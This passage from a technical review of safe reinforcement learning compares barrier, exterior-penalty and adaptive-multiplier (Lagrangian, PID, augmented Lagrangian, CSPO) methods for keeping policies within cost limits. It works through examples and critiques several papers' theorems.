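| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 2 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 2 |

Despite its name, this is an exterior penalty. It has no effect until the estimated cost passes the limit, so it lacks the resistance before the limit that Kervadec and colleagues saw as a barrier's main advantage over a penalty. The function is logarithmic only over a short stretch, where its slope rises from 0.5 to 2.

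CSAC-LB's penalty grows linearly once an action exceeds the limit by more than 0.75, so doubling the excess from 10 to 20 roughly doubles the penalty. The push on a badly unsafe action is therefore no stronger than on one that exceeds the limit by 0.75. The formula doesn't support the preprint's explanation of CSAC-LB's fast recovery, which is that the penalty "increases exponentially when constraints are strongly violated".

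A less obvious effect of the shift by 1 is that the learner settles further out. If the reward in the running example changes from 3θ to θ and the penalty stays the same, the two balance where the penalty's slope is 1, at an excess of 0.5. The policy therefore returns from further out but stops before reaching the limit. With the original reward of 3θ and μ = 2, it never returns. Raising μ to 5 makes recovery possible, but the learner settles at θ = 14/15, one unit further out than with the unshifted barrier.

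Raising μ does not fix this. The slope just above the limit is 1/μ, so it weakens as μ rises, and the penalty increasingly resembles a hard limit at d + 1. In Gather, where the limit is 0.1 bombs, that would be a limit of 1.1 bombs, 11 times the original.

CSAC-LB can still work in practice despite these calculations. Zhang and colleagues report good results in simulation and on a real four-legged robot, so a slope of 2 was presumably large enough for the reward and cost scales of those tasks. But under this formula the method's success depends on those scales, and the preprint leaves automatic adjustment of μ to future work.

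The preprint's theorem also does not establish that the extended barrier brings policies back within the limit. It states, without proof, that the gap between the best values of the constrained and penalised problems is "bounded by 0". On one reading, this follows easily because the penalty is zero for feasible policies, so the best penalised value is always at least as good as the best constrained value. But the same is true of any exterior penalty, including one too weak to bring any policy back.

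In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Zhang and colleagues no longer mention exponential growth. They credit fast recovery to a "non-vanishing gradient", which describes the linear extension outside the limit more accurately. They also describe using the higher of two cost critics' estimates to avoid underestimating violations.

### Proactive CPO

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the slope inside the limit and presents this as the method's main advantage. It applies the linear extension to the policy's expected cost, with no ReLU and no shift, so cost starts to weigh more heavily before a violation. This is what "preemptive penalty" means. The paper shortens the method's name to PCPO, an abbreviation already used for projection-based CPO, a 2020 method.

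Each update runs the current policy, estimates the gradients of the reward and the penalty, and takes a step of fixed length, measured by how much the action probabilities change. The update formula divides the combined gradient by its own length, so the penalty gradient can turn the step towards lower cost but can't lengthen it.

Fixed-length steps make the threshold at λ* sharper because, in a problem with a single parameter, each step depends only on the sign of the gradient. In the running example, the learner moves inwards at full speed with μ = 5 and outwards at full speed with μ = 2. That outward speed is the same as with no penalty, whereas under plain gradient ascent the penalty would have slowed the learner down.

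The method also adds an exploration bonus near the limit. The bonus grows with the size of an action's cost advantage, and a gate switches it off when g is far from zero on either side. According to Yang and colleagues, this encourages behaviour that stays within the limit. But the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises cost earns the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The bonus may help the policy explore the boundary, but the barrier has to steer the policy toward lower cost.

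The duality-gap theorem follows Kervadec and colleagues. The barrier's slope again serves as a multiplier, which never exceeds μ. For m constraints, the duality gap is at most m/μ plus a term for the exploration bonus. Raising μ shrinks only the m/μ term.

Yang and colleagues present a second theorem as guaranteeing a minimum improvement from one update to the next, but every term is negative in the case that covers policies on the straight part of the barrier. With one constraint, the theorem allows the objective to fall in a single update by more than the cost limit, which was 250 in one of their robot tasks. This bound is too loose to show that an infeasible policy recovers.

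The boldest claim in the Proactive CPO paper is that, for any initial policy and any number of updates T, the method's cumulative violation is smaller than that of methods with adaptive multipliers. The claimed margin, Δ(T), grows without bound as T increases. The proof is in an appendix.

This claim cannot hold in general as stated. If the limit is so loose that no policy can exceed it, both methods have zero violation, and the claim would require Proactive CPO to have less than zero. The claim also fails whenever the multiplier method's total violation stays finite, because Proactive CPO's total cannot be negative and so can be lower by at most that finite amount.

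In the running example, which method does better depends on μ. Suppose a multiplier starts at zero and rises by 0.1 × θ at each update, with the same step size of 0.1 for θ. Starting from θ = 1, the learner drifts out to about 3.4, but the multiplier keeps growing, passes 3 and brings the learner back inside the limit after 29 updates. By then, a learner using the extended barrier with μ = 2 and plain gradient steps has reached θ = 3.9 and is still moving outwards. The multiplier method then swings back and forth across the limit with bounded violations, while the barrier learner's violations grow forever.

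With μ = 5 and small steps, the result reverses. The barrier learner returns once and settles inside the limit, while the multiplier learner keeps oscillating, so the gap between their total violations grows without bound. Yang and colleagues' claim describes this situation well, and Proactive CPO finished below the cost limit in all four of their speed-limited robot tasks. But the advantage requires a μ above λ* and a multiplier that never settles, and neither follows from the choice of starting policy.

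## The case for penalising only violations

Plain and extended barriers both penalise a policy for coming close to the limit. Some researchers object to this because the constraint only requires g to be zero or less, so a policy just inside the limit satisfies it as fully as one far inside. They argue that once the policy satisfies the constraint, the learner should pursue reward alone. An exterior penalty allows this because it is zero while the constraint holds and positive when the policy violates it.

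Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an objective that penalises only violations is the same as ordinary policy optimisation when every constraint holds. Training can also start from any policy, safe or unsafe, without a separate recovery phase. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, add that too large a penalty makes a policy so cautious that it stops exploring.

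### A linear and a quadratic penalty

The simplest exterior penalty is the hinge, φ(g) = κ·max(0, g). Its slope is zero inside the limit and κ outside.

In the running example, with reward 3θ, g = θ and a step size of 0.1, a hinge penalty with κ = 5 brings θ from 1 to the limit at 0 in five updates. The penalty switches off there, so θ moves back into violation and then cycles through 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0. With a step size of 0.01, θ stays within 0.03 of the limit once it gets there. The penalised objective has its maximum at exactly θ = 0, the best feasible point.

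Three of the five points in that cycle violate the constraint. The average slope over a full cycle must equal the reward gradient, so the learner spends a fraction 3/κ of its updates outside the limit. With κ = 20, the fraction falls to 15%, but each inward jump is 1.7.

With κ = 2, the learner moves outwards by 0.1 at every update and never returns. The slope of the hinge must exceed the optimal multiplier λ*, which is 3 here. The same threshold applies to the straight part of a smoothed barrier.

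A quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)·max(0, g)², has slope ρg outside the limit. With ρ = 10, the slope at θ = 1 is 10, and one update takes the learner to 0.3. It stays there, still in violation, because the slope at 0.3 is 3, which cancels the reward gradient. A learner that starts safely at θ = −1 stops at the same place, because the slope is zero up to the limit and doesn't prevent the crossing.

The excess cost at the stationary point is λ*/ρ, so ρ = 100 reduces it to 0.03 and ρ = 3,000 to 0.001. But a larger ρ needs smaller steps. With ρ = 100 and a step size of 0.1, the first update moves θ from 1 to −8.7. One advantage of the quadratic penalty over the hinge is that it keeps the violation finite in this example for any ρ, as the parabolic extension of the barrier does.

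### Why an exact penalty needs a kink

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solutions as the constrained one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the hinge when κ is at least λ* (with several constraints, at least the largest of their multipliers). Write J* for the best feasible reward. For any policy,

J − κ·max(0, g) ≤ J − λ*·max(0, g) ≤ J − λ*g ≤ J*

The first step uses κ ≥ λ*, and the second uses max(0, g) ≥ g. The third assumes that no policy can score above J* after λ* is subtracted for each unit of excess cost. No policy can therefore score above J* on the penalised objective, and the best feasible policy scores exactly J*.

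The weight has to be larger than λ*, although the theorem allows equality. With κ = 3 in the running example, the penalised objective is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so a policy at θ = 100 scores the same as one at the limit. *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) states the general theorem with a strict inequality. As with the bound for IPO, the third step is less secure for neural networks, because the proof derives it from first-order optimality conditions.

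Smooth penalties are generally not exact. As *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains, a smooth penalty that is zero inside the limit must also have zero slope at the limit. Nothing there opposes the reward gradient, so the best feasible policy can be a stationary point only if that gradient is zero. The hinge avoids this because its slope jumps from 0 to κ at the limit.

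According to *The Unified Separation Condition*, a smooth quadratic penalty typically reaches exact feasibility only as its weight goes to infinity, and the growing weight makes the problem harder to solve numerically. Some penalties avoid this limitation without a kink. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) describes penalties that have an additional parameter and need not have a kink. *Smooth exact penalty functions II* (2018) shows that one specially built smooth penalty is exact whenever the ordinary kinked one is, but the weight it requires grows roughly as the square of the weight the kinked one requires. If the hinge needed a weight of 100, the smooth version would need one on the order of 10,000.

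### P3O

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, adds the hinge to PPO. Leaving aside PPO's limits on the size of an update, it maximises

E[ pA ] − κ·max(0, E[ pA_C ] + (1 − γ)g)

where p is the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. The factor 1 − γ puts the excess cost on the same scale as the advantages.

The expression inside the hinge predicts the excess cost after the update. P3O takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience, and the penalty switches off partway through these steps if the prediction falls to zero. If the policy is far outside the limit, the prediction stays positive and the penalty's slope is κ at every step.

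One test of P3O shows why it helps to be able to start from any policy, safe or unsafe. A robot had to navigate among small hazards and solid pillars, with a separate cost limit for each. At first it violated the hazard limit but rarely touched a pillar, because random movement seldom took it that far. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit became the harder one to satisfy. By the end of training, the robot was within both limits, and P3O had used the same objective throughout.

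The exactness theorem assumes that the learner can average over the states that the new policy will visit, but P3O has data only from the current policy. A second theorem bounds the resulting error by a term proportional to κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ measures how far the policy has moved.

### EPO

Gao and colleagues consider the hinge too weak far from the limit, where its constant slope brings a badly infeasible policy back slowly. Their algorithm, Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO), mixes a linear and a quadratic term when g is positive:

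φ(g) = κ[ wg + (1 − w)g² ]

EPO first rescales g to a standard range. The linear share of the penalty, w, is 1 up to an excess of 0.5, 0.5 from there up to an excess of 1, and 0 beyond that. The penalty's slope is therefore κ close to the limit and 2κg far from it. In the running example, with κ = 5 and no rescaling, EPO takes the learner from θ = 4 to 0.3 in one update, while the hinge penalty needs 20 updates just to reach the limit.

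The Penalty Metric Network produces the penalty. It contains two cost critics, one learning to predict the excess cost and the other its square. Only the critics are learned; the thresholds for w are fixed.

EPO has three guarantees. Raising κ never increases the violation at the solution, the solutions approach the constrained optimum as κ goes to infinity, and the penalty is exact when w = 1 and κ > λ*. The third guarantee is the reason for using w = 1 near the limit. All three concern the global optimum of the penalised problem, so they don't establish that successive updates move an infeasible policy back to the feasible region.

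In practice, EPO uses a different penalty from the one Gao and colleagues analyse. They argue that the hinge's kink gives inaccurate gradients at the limit, where the best policy often lies, so they replace max(0, g) with the smooth curve log(1 + e^g) and multiply the weight by e^g. The slope is then κ/2 at the limit and still about κ/10 one unit inside it, so this version also penalises safe policies. At an excess of 3, the slope is about 117κ, compared with 6κ in the analysed version.

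Once the kink is smoothed out, the penalty is no longer exact. With κ = 5 in the running example, the smooth version settles at g = 0.12, which violates the constraint even though κ exceeds λ*. With κ = 20 it settles at −0.76, well inside the limit, and only κ = 6 puts it exactly at the limit. Gao and colleagues state that their convergence results still hold for this version. Increasing the weight does make the policy feasible, but in this example it also keeps pushing the policy further inside the limit, which lowers reward. The smooth version may still be worth using, since it trained more stably than the hinge in Gao and colleagues' test on one navigation task.

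### IP3O

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, think a penalty that waits for a violation comes too late and makes training unstable near the limit. Their algorithm, Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), keeps the hinge outside the limit and continues it inside with a curve that flattens out:

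φ(g) = κg  if g ≥ 0

φ(g) = κα(e^(g/α) − 1)  if g < 0

The penalty's slope is κ at the limit and beyond it, and κe^(g/α) inside it. The penalty is negative for safe policies, so it acts as a bonus for slack. This bonus levels off as slack grows, because a bonus that kept growing would encourage ever more caution.

This makes IP3O closer to a smoothed barrier than to an exterior penalty. Hazra and colleagues present it as a remedy for methods that act only after a violation. They include IPO among those methods, although its log barrier acts only inside the limit.

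The first theorem in the IP3O paper is that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever κ ≥ λ*. The running example contradicts this. With the paper's weight of 20 and α = 0.5, the learner settles at g = −0.95, where the penalty's slope has fallen to 3, and earns a reward of −2.85 when 0 is available. The proof requires that the penalty of a feasible policy never fall below λ*g, but at g = −0.1 the penalty is about −1.8, while λ*g is −0.3. This step is valid only when κ equals λ*. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the penalty limits the achievable reward, and a second theorem includes a term for this loss.

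The loss may be small in practice. The learner settles at a slack of α·log(κ/λ*), so making the weight κ 100 times larger adds only 2.3 units of slack when α = 0.5, and the cost limit in the main experiments was 25. Tests on two running robots fit this formula. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations, as less slack would.

The penalty slopes compare as follows, with EPO's g on its rescaled range:

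| Penalty | Just inside the limit | At the limit | Far beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0 | ρg |
| P3O | 0 | jumps from 0 to κ | κ |
| EPO, as analysed | 0 | jumps from 0 to κ | 2κg |
| EPO, as implemented | slightly below κ/2 | κ/2 | about 2κg·e^g |
| IP3O | slightly below κ | κ | κ |

### A convergence result for quadratic penalties

The theorems so far describe the solutions of penalised problems, but not how long a learner takes to find them. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) prove a result about this learning time in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. They study an agent that has no reward and tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible while respecting a constraint, such as a limit on cost. Their method follows the gradient of this objective minus a quadratic penalty, β·max(0, g)².

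A quadratic penalty with weight β leaves a violation proportional to 1/β, so reducing the violation to ε requires a β of order 1/ε. The method needs on the order of β³/ε³ runs of the policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1/ε⁶ for this choice of β. The final policy's objective is then within ε of the best, and the policy violates the constraint by at most ε, both on average over the randomness of training. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only averages over the whole of training.

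The barrier method LB-SGD has the same convergence rate as the penalty method, but it requires a safe starting point and then stays safe throughout training. The penalty method can start anywhere, but it guarantees only that the final solution is nearly feasible.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The objective and the constraint are smooth, and both are well behaved as functions of how often the agent visits each state and action (concave for the objective, convex for the constraint).
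- Locally, any small change in those visit frequencies corresponds to a comparably small change in the policy's parameters. The problem then has no poor local optima to trap the learner.
- Strong duality holds, meaning that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as one that puts a suitable price on cost.

Wolf and colleagues verify the assumption about parameters for policies that store separate numbers for each state and action. The theorem generally does not cover deep networks, but it does not require a policy with slack, so it can cover a cost limit of zero, which the log barrier cannot.

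### Large weights and noisy costs

Since λ* is unknown before training, a designer who wants to ensure recovery will choose a large weight. Belouadah and colleagues object that penalty methods need carefully tuned, often large weights, and that a poor choice causes either excessive caution or persistent violations.

A large weight also multiplies errors in the cost estimates. Suppose the true cost gradient in the running example is 1, but sampling error raises the estimate to 1.2. With κ = 5, this error changes the update's direction term by 1, a third of the reward gradient, and with κ = 50 the change is 10, more than three times the reward gradient. In a network with many parameters, such errors can outweigh the information about reward in the batch.

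Errors in g itself also matter because they can turn the hinge on or off. If the estimate of g has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the hinge's average slope is κ times the probability that the estimate is positive. With small steps, the learner settles about 0.25σ outside the limit when κ = 5 and about one σ inside it when κ = 20. On average the noise rounds off the kink, so the hinge is no longer exact. The quadratic penalty's slope includes the error multiplied by ρ, so an error of 0.1 in g changes the slope by 1 when ρ = 10 and by 100 when ρ = 1,000.

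Zhang and colleagues reply that this problem is limited because the hinge penalty is exact. The hinge needs a weight only somewhat above λ*, so the error bound κm√δ stays finite, while a quadratic penalty needs an ever larger weight. Setting κ higher than necessary still loosens the bound, and doubling κ means cutting δ to a quarter to keep the same accuracy. They offer two procedures for choosing κ. One raises κ gradually up to a cap. The other keeps κ fixed and rescales the advantages to a standard range, and they report stable results over a wide range of κ.

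Experiments by Wolf and colleagues give some support to the view that overestimating the weight β is tolerable. In a small grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from about 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. Once β was large enough for the policy to satisfy the constraint, the final objective hardly changed. On a pole-balancing task, raising β from 10 to 200 also left the final results similar, though these varied widely between runs. In their theory, larger batches offset the noise, and the required batch size grows with β². The small slowdown therefore suggests that the proven requirement is pessimistic.

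Rescaling the advantages is only a partial answer. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a version of P3O in which the violation term is the predicted excess divided by the standard deviation of the batch's cost advantages. This does not move the switching point, but it makes the weight of cost relative to reward vary from batch to batch. When costly events are rare, the standard deviation tends to be small, so the weight on cost rises even though the batch contains little information about cost. The method also has a separate weight to tune for each constraint. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), whose update reduces to P3O's when the current policy is infeasible, likewise requires the designer to choose the weight, and varies it on a linear schedule during training.

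## The case for a penalty weight that adapts during training

Barrier and penalty methods both require the designer to choose a number before training, but the right choice depends on the optimal multiplier λ*, which is not yet known. Lagrangian methods remove this requirement by learning the weight on cost along with the policy. The algorithm raises the weight while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this weight, the multiplier λ, as a learned price of violating the constraint.

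Even knowing λ* might not be enough, because the pressure on cost changes as an agent gets better at earning reward. Stooke and colleagues add that each iteration improves the policy only part of the way, so a multiplier that starts at λ* may still have to change. In the running example, with reward 3θ and excess cost g = θ, the learner stayed one unit over the limit when the weight was fixed at exactly 3.

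An adaptive weight also allows training to end with the policy exactly at the constraint limit. λ stops changing only when g is zero, or when λ has fallen to zero and the policy has slack, so if λ settles at a positive value, g must be zero. A log barrier would instead keep the policy inside the limit, while a quadratic penalty would let it settle outside the limit.

### PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian

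The standard update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K·g)

where K is the multiplier's learning rate. The policy follows ∇J − λ∇g, so λ takes the place of the penalty slope. The slope of a fixed penalty depends only on the current violation, whereas λ depends on all the violations so far.

PPO-Lagrangian has been a common baseline since the Safety Gym benchmark popularised it. It measures g from freshly sampled episodes, updates λ once per iteration, and then runs PPO with A − λA_C in place of the ordinary advantage. Much of its appeal is that it needs only small changes to existing code.

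SAC-Lagrangian does the same for soft actor-critic, which CSAC-LB also builds on. For a batch of stored states, the cost critic predicts the future cost Q_C(s,a) of the actions the current policy would take. λ rises when the average prediction exceeds the limit d and falls when it is below. The policy then maximises the reward critic's prediction minus the weighted cost, Q(s,a) − λQ_C(s,a), plus the usual bonus for varied actions. A critic that underestimates cost therefore also keeps λ too low. Zhang and colleagues add in the CSAC-LB preprint that training becomes less robust when violations are rare.

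### Why the weight arrives late

As in the comparison with Proactive CPO, suppose the learner starts at θ = 1 with λ = 0, and both learning rates are 0.1. θ rises to 3.37 before λ passes 3, and the learner gets back inside the limit after 29 updates.

By that time λ has reached 6.6, more than twice the weight needed. λ falls only while the policy has slack, so θ keeps moving inwards until it reaches about −3.9, where the reward is −11.8, compared with a best feasible reward of 0.

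The delay occurs because each update adds only 0.1 × g to λ, so λ cannot rise from 0 to 3 until the excess costs add up to 30. A designer can shorten the delay by raising K or starting λ higher, but choosing a good starting value again requires some idea of λ*.

With very small steps, the updates become a pair of differential equations. Let α be the multiplier's learning rate divided by the policy's, which is 1 here:

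dθ/dt = 3 − λ

dλ/dt = αθ

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²θ/dt² = −αθ

This equation has no friction term, which would contain dθ/dt, so it describes a weight on a frictionless spring. The quantity αθ² + (λ − 3)² stays constant, so with α = 1 the pair (θ, λ) circles the solution (0, 3) without approaching it. Starting with λ at exactly 3 makes the circle smaller, but θ still swings between 1 and −1 indefinitely.

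The floor at λ = 0 changes this slightly. Without it, the pair would start at θ = 1 and λ = 0 and follow a circle of radius √10, about 3.16, which goes below λ = 0. The floor holds λ at zero until θ drifts back to the limit. From there the pair follows a circle of radius 3, which never goes below λ = 0, so the floor has no further effect. The largest violation in every later cycle is 3, three times the violation at the start.

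The violation peaks a quarter of a cycle before the multiplier on such a circle. Stooke and colleagues observed the same 90-degree lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout the run.

The oscillation in the example has no damping because the reward and cost are both straight lines. In the general equation, which Stooke and colleagues take from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, damping comes from the curvature of the negated reward plus λ times the curvature of the cost. If this sum curves upwards in every direction, the oscillation dies out and the learner converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, but this condition is not guaranteed for a neural network.

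Raising α is the simplest remedy. If cost starts at the limit and λ starts at 0, the peak violation is 3/√α, so a multiplier that learns 100 times faster cuts it from 3 to 0.3. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, faster multipliers also made the cost swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but reward eventually fell. With a noisy cost estimate, a fast multiplier jumped between values that gave almost no weight to cost and values that gave almost no weight to reward, so the agent made less progress on the task. The convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues cite don't cover fast multipliers, because they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy.

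### Proportional and derivative control

To an engineer, the standard update is a familiar device. A controller that responds to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and oscillation with a 90-degree lag is a sign of poor tuning. The usual cure is to add two more terms, one for the current error and one for its rate of change, which makes a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

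λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·S + K_D·r)

Here S is the running sum of the excess costs, with a floor at zero, and r is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method.

The proportional term supplies the missing friction. If λ contains an extra βθ, the equation for the running example becomes

d²θ/dt² = −β·dθ/dt − αθ

With α = 1 and β = 2, θ returns to the limit without overshooting. In the discrete version, with learning rates of 0.1 as before, the learner drifts only to 1.25 instead of 3.37. It then approaches the limit slowly from outside, and the violation drops below 0.1 after 45 updates. The plain multiplier gets inside the limit sooner, but only by first building up far too much weight.

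The derivative term acts while cost is rising, even before the policy reaches the limit. In continuous time, a derivative weight of 3 makes the learner move outwards at a quarter of its former speed, which cuts the worst violation in each swing from 3 to 1.5. The derivative term alone doesn't make the swings die out in this example, because it adds nothing while cost is falling. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability, and they smooth the proportional and derivative signals to cope with noisy costs.

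In Safety Gym tests by Stooke and colleagues, proportional control removed most of the oscillation across a wide range of values for K_I while keeping reward relatively high. Adding derivative control removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the rise of cost towards the limit. Stooke and colleagues tuned the three constants by hand and present this as evidence that the method is easy to use. Belouadah and colleagues consider the extra constants a drawback.

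Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole policy update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier cannot cause a huge step, but this limits how fast the policy can recover. In the running example, the update becomes (3 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is 3 outwards when λ is zero but never more than 1 inwards, however large λ gets.

The second change rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. Without this rescaling, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the controller's constants by ten. On one navigation task, learning curves with rescaling were nearly identical for reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. Rescaling also makes 1 a reasonable starting guess for λ, although λ* remains unknown.

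*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) takes the control analogy further by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the combined effect of all unknown influences on the cost and compensates for it. The paper shows that the plain and PID multipliers are, in form, special cases of its method. It also reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation.

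### The augmented Lagrangian

Another way to add friction is to keep the slow multiplier and add a quadratic penalty to the objective. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with PPO and call the algorithm APPO. As Belouadah and colleagues set it out, the total weight on cost is

max(0, λ + σg)

where σ is the penalty factor. The quadratic part responds to a violation at once, before λ has had time to move. It also reaches inside the limit: the weight becomes positive at g = −λ/σ, which is −0.3 when λ = 3 and σ = 10.

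The quadratic penalty and the multiplier λ make up for each other's weaknesses. The penalty alone leaves some violation in place, but once λ has reached λ*, the policy can stay at the limit without the penalty. Like the hinge, the augmented Lagrangian is exact for a large enough finite weight σ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* also uses the penalty's immediate effect to offset the multiplier's delay.

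In the running example, the quadratic part contributes σθ to the weight, so the equation of motion is the PID one with σ in place of β. With exact gradients and a single equality constraint, the quadratic penalty and proportional control make identical updates. Stooke and colleagues argue that proportional control is preferable because the quadratic penalty adds a term for the curvature of the cost that may work against the damping. But their equation for proportional control contains the same term, because it multiplies that curvature by λ, which now includes the proportional part.

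The PID method computes λ once per iteration and holds it fixed while PPO takes its gradient steps. In APPO, the penalty depends on the predicted excess cost, which changes with every step, so its effect on the policy weakens as the policy nears the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues object that σ in APPO sets both the strength of the correction and the step size of the multiplier update, λ ← max(0, λ + σg), so a large σ corrects strongly but also makes λ grow aggressively. How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves between multiplier updates. In the running example, let σ = 2 and start λ at 0. If the learner maximises the augmented objective completely before each update, θ goes to 1.5, λ rises by 2 × 1.5 to 3, and the next maximisation puts θ at 0. If it instead takes a single step of 0.1 per multiplier update, the friction and the faster multiplier cancel out near the solution,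 and the oscillation never fades.

Using separate constants avoids the problem. *PPO-EAL* (2026), an augmented Lagrangian version of PPO for robot control, has one coefficient for the quadratic term and separate learning rates for the multipliers. Belouadah and colleagues also list a separate multiplier learning rate (0.035) alongside the penalty factor (0.2) in the settings for their own APPO runs, so their objection may apply more to the textbook algorithm than to the version they tested.

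*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) directly compares the augmented and standard Lagrangian methods, using policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise. The augmented method had a steadier multiplier and reached the safety threshold significantly faster. In the paper's timings for soft actor-critic, adding the quadratic term did not noticeably change training time.

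### Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization

PID control and the augmented Lagrangian give the same weight to a violation of a given size wherever it occurs. Belouadah and colleagues think this ignores useful information, because the distance back to the limit depends on how steep the cost is. Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adjusts the correction based on that steepness.

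The derivation starts from a geometric question: what is the smallest change in the parameters, Δ, that brings an infeasible policy back to the limit? For small changes, the new excess cost is about g + ∇g·Δ. Setting this to zero and minimising the length of Δ gives

Δ = −g·∇g / ‖∇g‖²

The step points straight down the cost gradient, and its length is g/‖∇g‖, the estimated distance to the limit. One factor of ‖∇g‖ in the denominator cancels the length of the gradient vector, and the other accounts for how much a step of a given length changes the cost.

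Going the whole way in one step would be risky with noisy estimates, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation, where α is between 0 and 1 (and has nothing to do with the ratio of learning rates above). It also doesn't take the step directly, which would mean ignoring reward. Instead it adds a penalty whose gradient at the current policy equals the desired step:

(α/2)·w·max(0, g)², with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε)

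The small constant ε prevents division by zero. CSPO computes w at the start of each iteration and holds it fixed during the policy's gradient steps. An ordinary multiplier runs alongside, so the effective weight on cost is

λ_eff = λ + α·w·max(0, g)

This is a quadratic penalty plus a multiplier, as in an augmented Lagrangian, except that the penalty weight depends on the cost gradient. In a policy-gradient step of size η, the correction lowers g by about ηαg, regardless of the cost gradient's length. With a fixed quadratic weight, the reduction would be a hundred times larger where the cost gradient is ten times longer.

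In the running example the cost gradient is 1, so w = 1. With α = 0.85, the value Belouadah and colleagues use for robot locomotion, a learner that starts at θ = 1 and λ = 0 drifts out to 1.97 and gets back inside the limit after 30 updates, one more than with the plain multiplier. But the violation is much smaller, and λ is 3.9 instead of 6.6 when the learner gets back inside the limit, so the learner moves less far inside it afterwards and gives up less reward.

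Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra penalty leaves the solutions unchanged. At any solution the policy is feasible, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero, leaving only the conditions of the original problem. Because the proof holds for any value of w, it doesn't justify dividing by the squared gradient length. It also doesn't cover how training reaches a solution.

A second result does concern the route. For a small enough step, the violation is certain to shrink if

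g > δ / (α·w·‖∇g‖²)

where δ is an upper bound on the length of the reward gradient times an upper bound on the length of the cost gradient. Because w‖∇g‖² stays close to 1, the threshold is roughly δ/α. Below it, the pull of reward may be stronger than the correction. In the running example δ is 3, so the threshold is 3/0.85, about 3.5. The learner that started at θ = 1 was well below this, which is why it moved outwards at first.

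The proof leaves out λ's contribution, so the true threshold falls as λ rises. In the example, it is about 1.2 when λ = 2. Still, the guarantee covers only large violations, not the small ones where a policy hovering around the limit spends most of its time.

Dividing by steepness also fixes the threshold's distance in parameter space, so a steep cost can rise a long way before the correction alone is sure to outweigh the reward gradient. If the cost in the example were ten times as steep, g = 10θ, the threshold would still be at θ = 3.5, but the excess cost there would be 35. Belouadah and colleagues intend the correction to be small where the cost is steep, to avoid overshooting, but the method then relies more on the slow multiplier where each step outwards raises the cost most.

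A larger α lowers the threshold but reduces reward during recovery. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.3 for navigation tasks, where they expect violations to build up gradually. They also give a rule that automatically sets α to the violation divided by the cost limit, capped at 1.

An idealised version of CSPO provably reaches a point where the gradient and the violation are both at most ε within on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps. The proof requires that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack, that λ has an upper bound, and that the policy learning rate shrinks with ε⁴. It also treats w as a constant, though the algorithm recomputes w at every iteration.

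### When the cost gradient is unreliable

CSPO relies on the cost gradient more than the other methods do, because it uses the gradient to set both the direction and the strength of the correction. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation becomes less effective when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

Noise can make the weight too small or too large. Suppose the true cost gradient has length 1 and sampling error adds a random vector with a typical length of 3. The squared length of the estimate is then about 10 on average, and the correction is roughly ten times too weak. The correction is too strong where cost is high but barely depends on what the policy does. The true gradient there is close to zero, so the estimate is mostly noise, and a small denominator turns that noise into a large step in a random direction.

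Discontinuous costs can make CSPO overshoot even without noise. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it is inside a hazard and 0 outside. Averaging over random actions smooths the jump, but as the policy becomes less random, its expected cost becomes nearly flat inside the hazard, with a steep drop at the edge. The gradient in the flat region is tiny, so CSPO's linear approximation places the limit far away, and CSPO takes a big step. The approximation fails at the drop, and the policy may land much further inside the safe region than necessary.

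CSPO therefore clips w to a fixed range and averages it over iterations. However, the upper bound weakens the correction on flat stretches, where the method was meant to help most, and averaging brings back a little of the delay that the correction was meant to remove.

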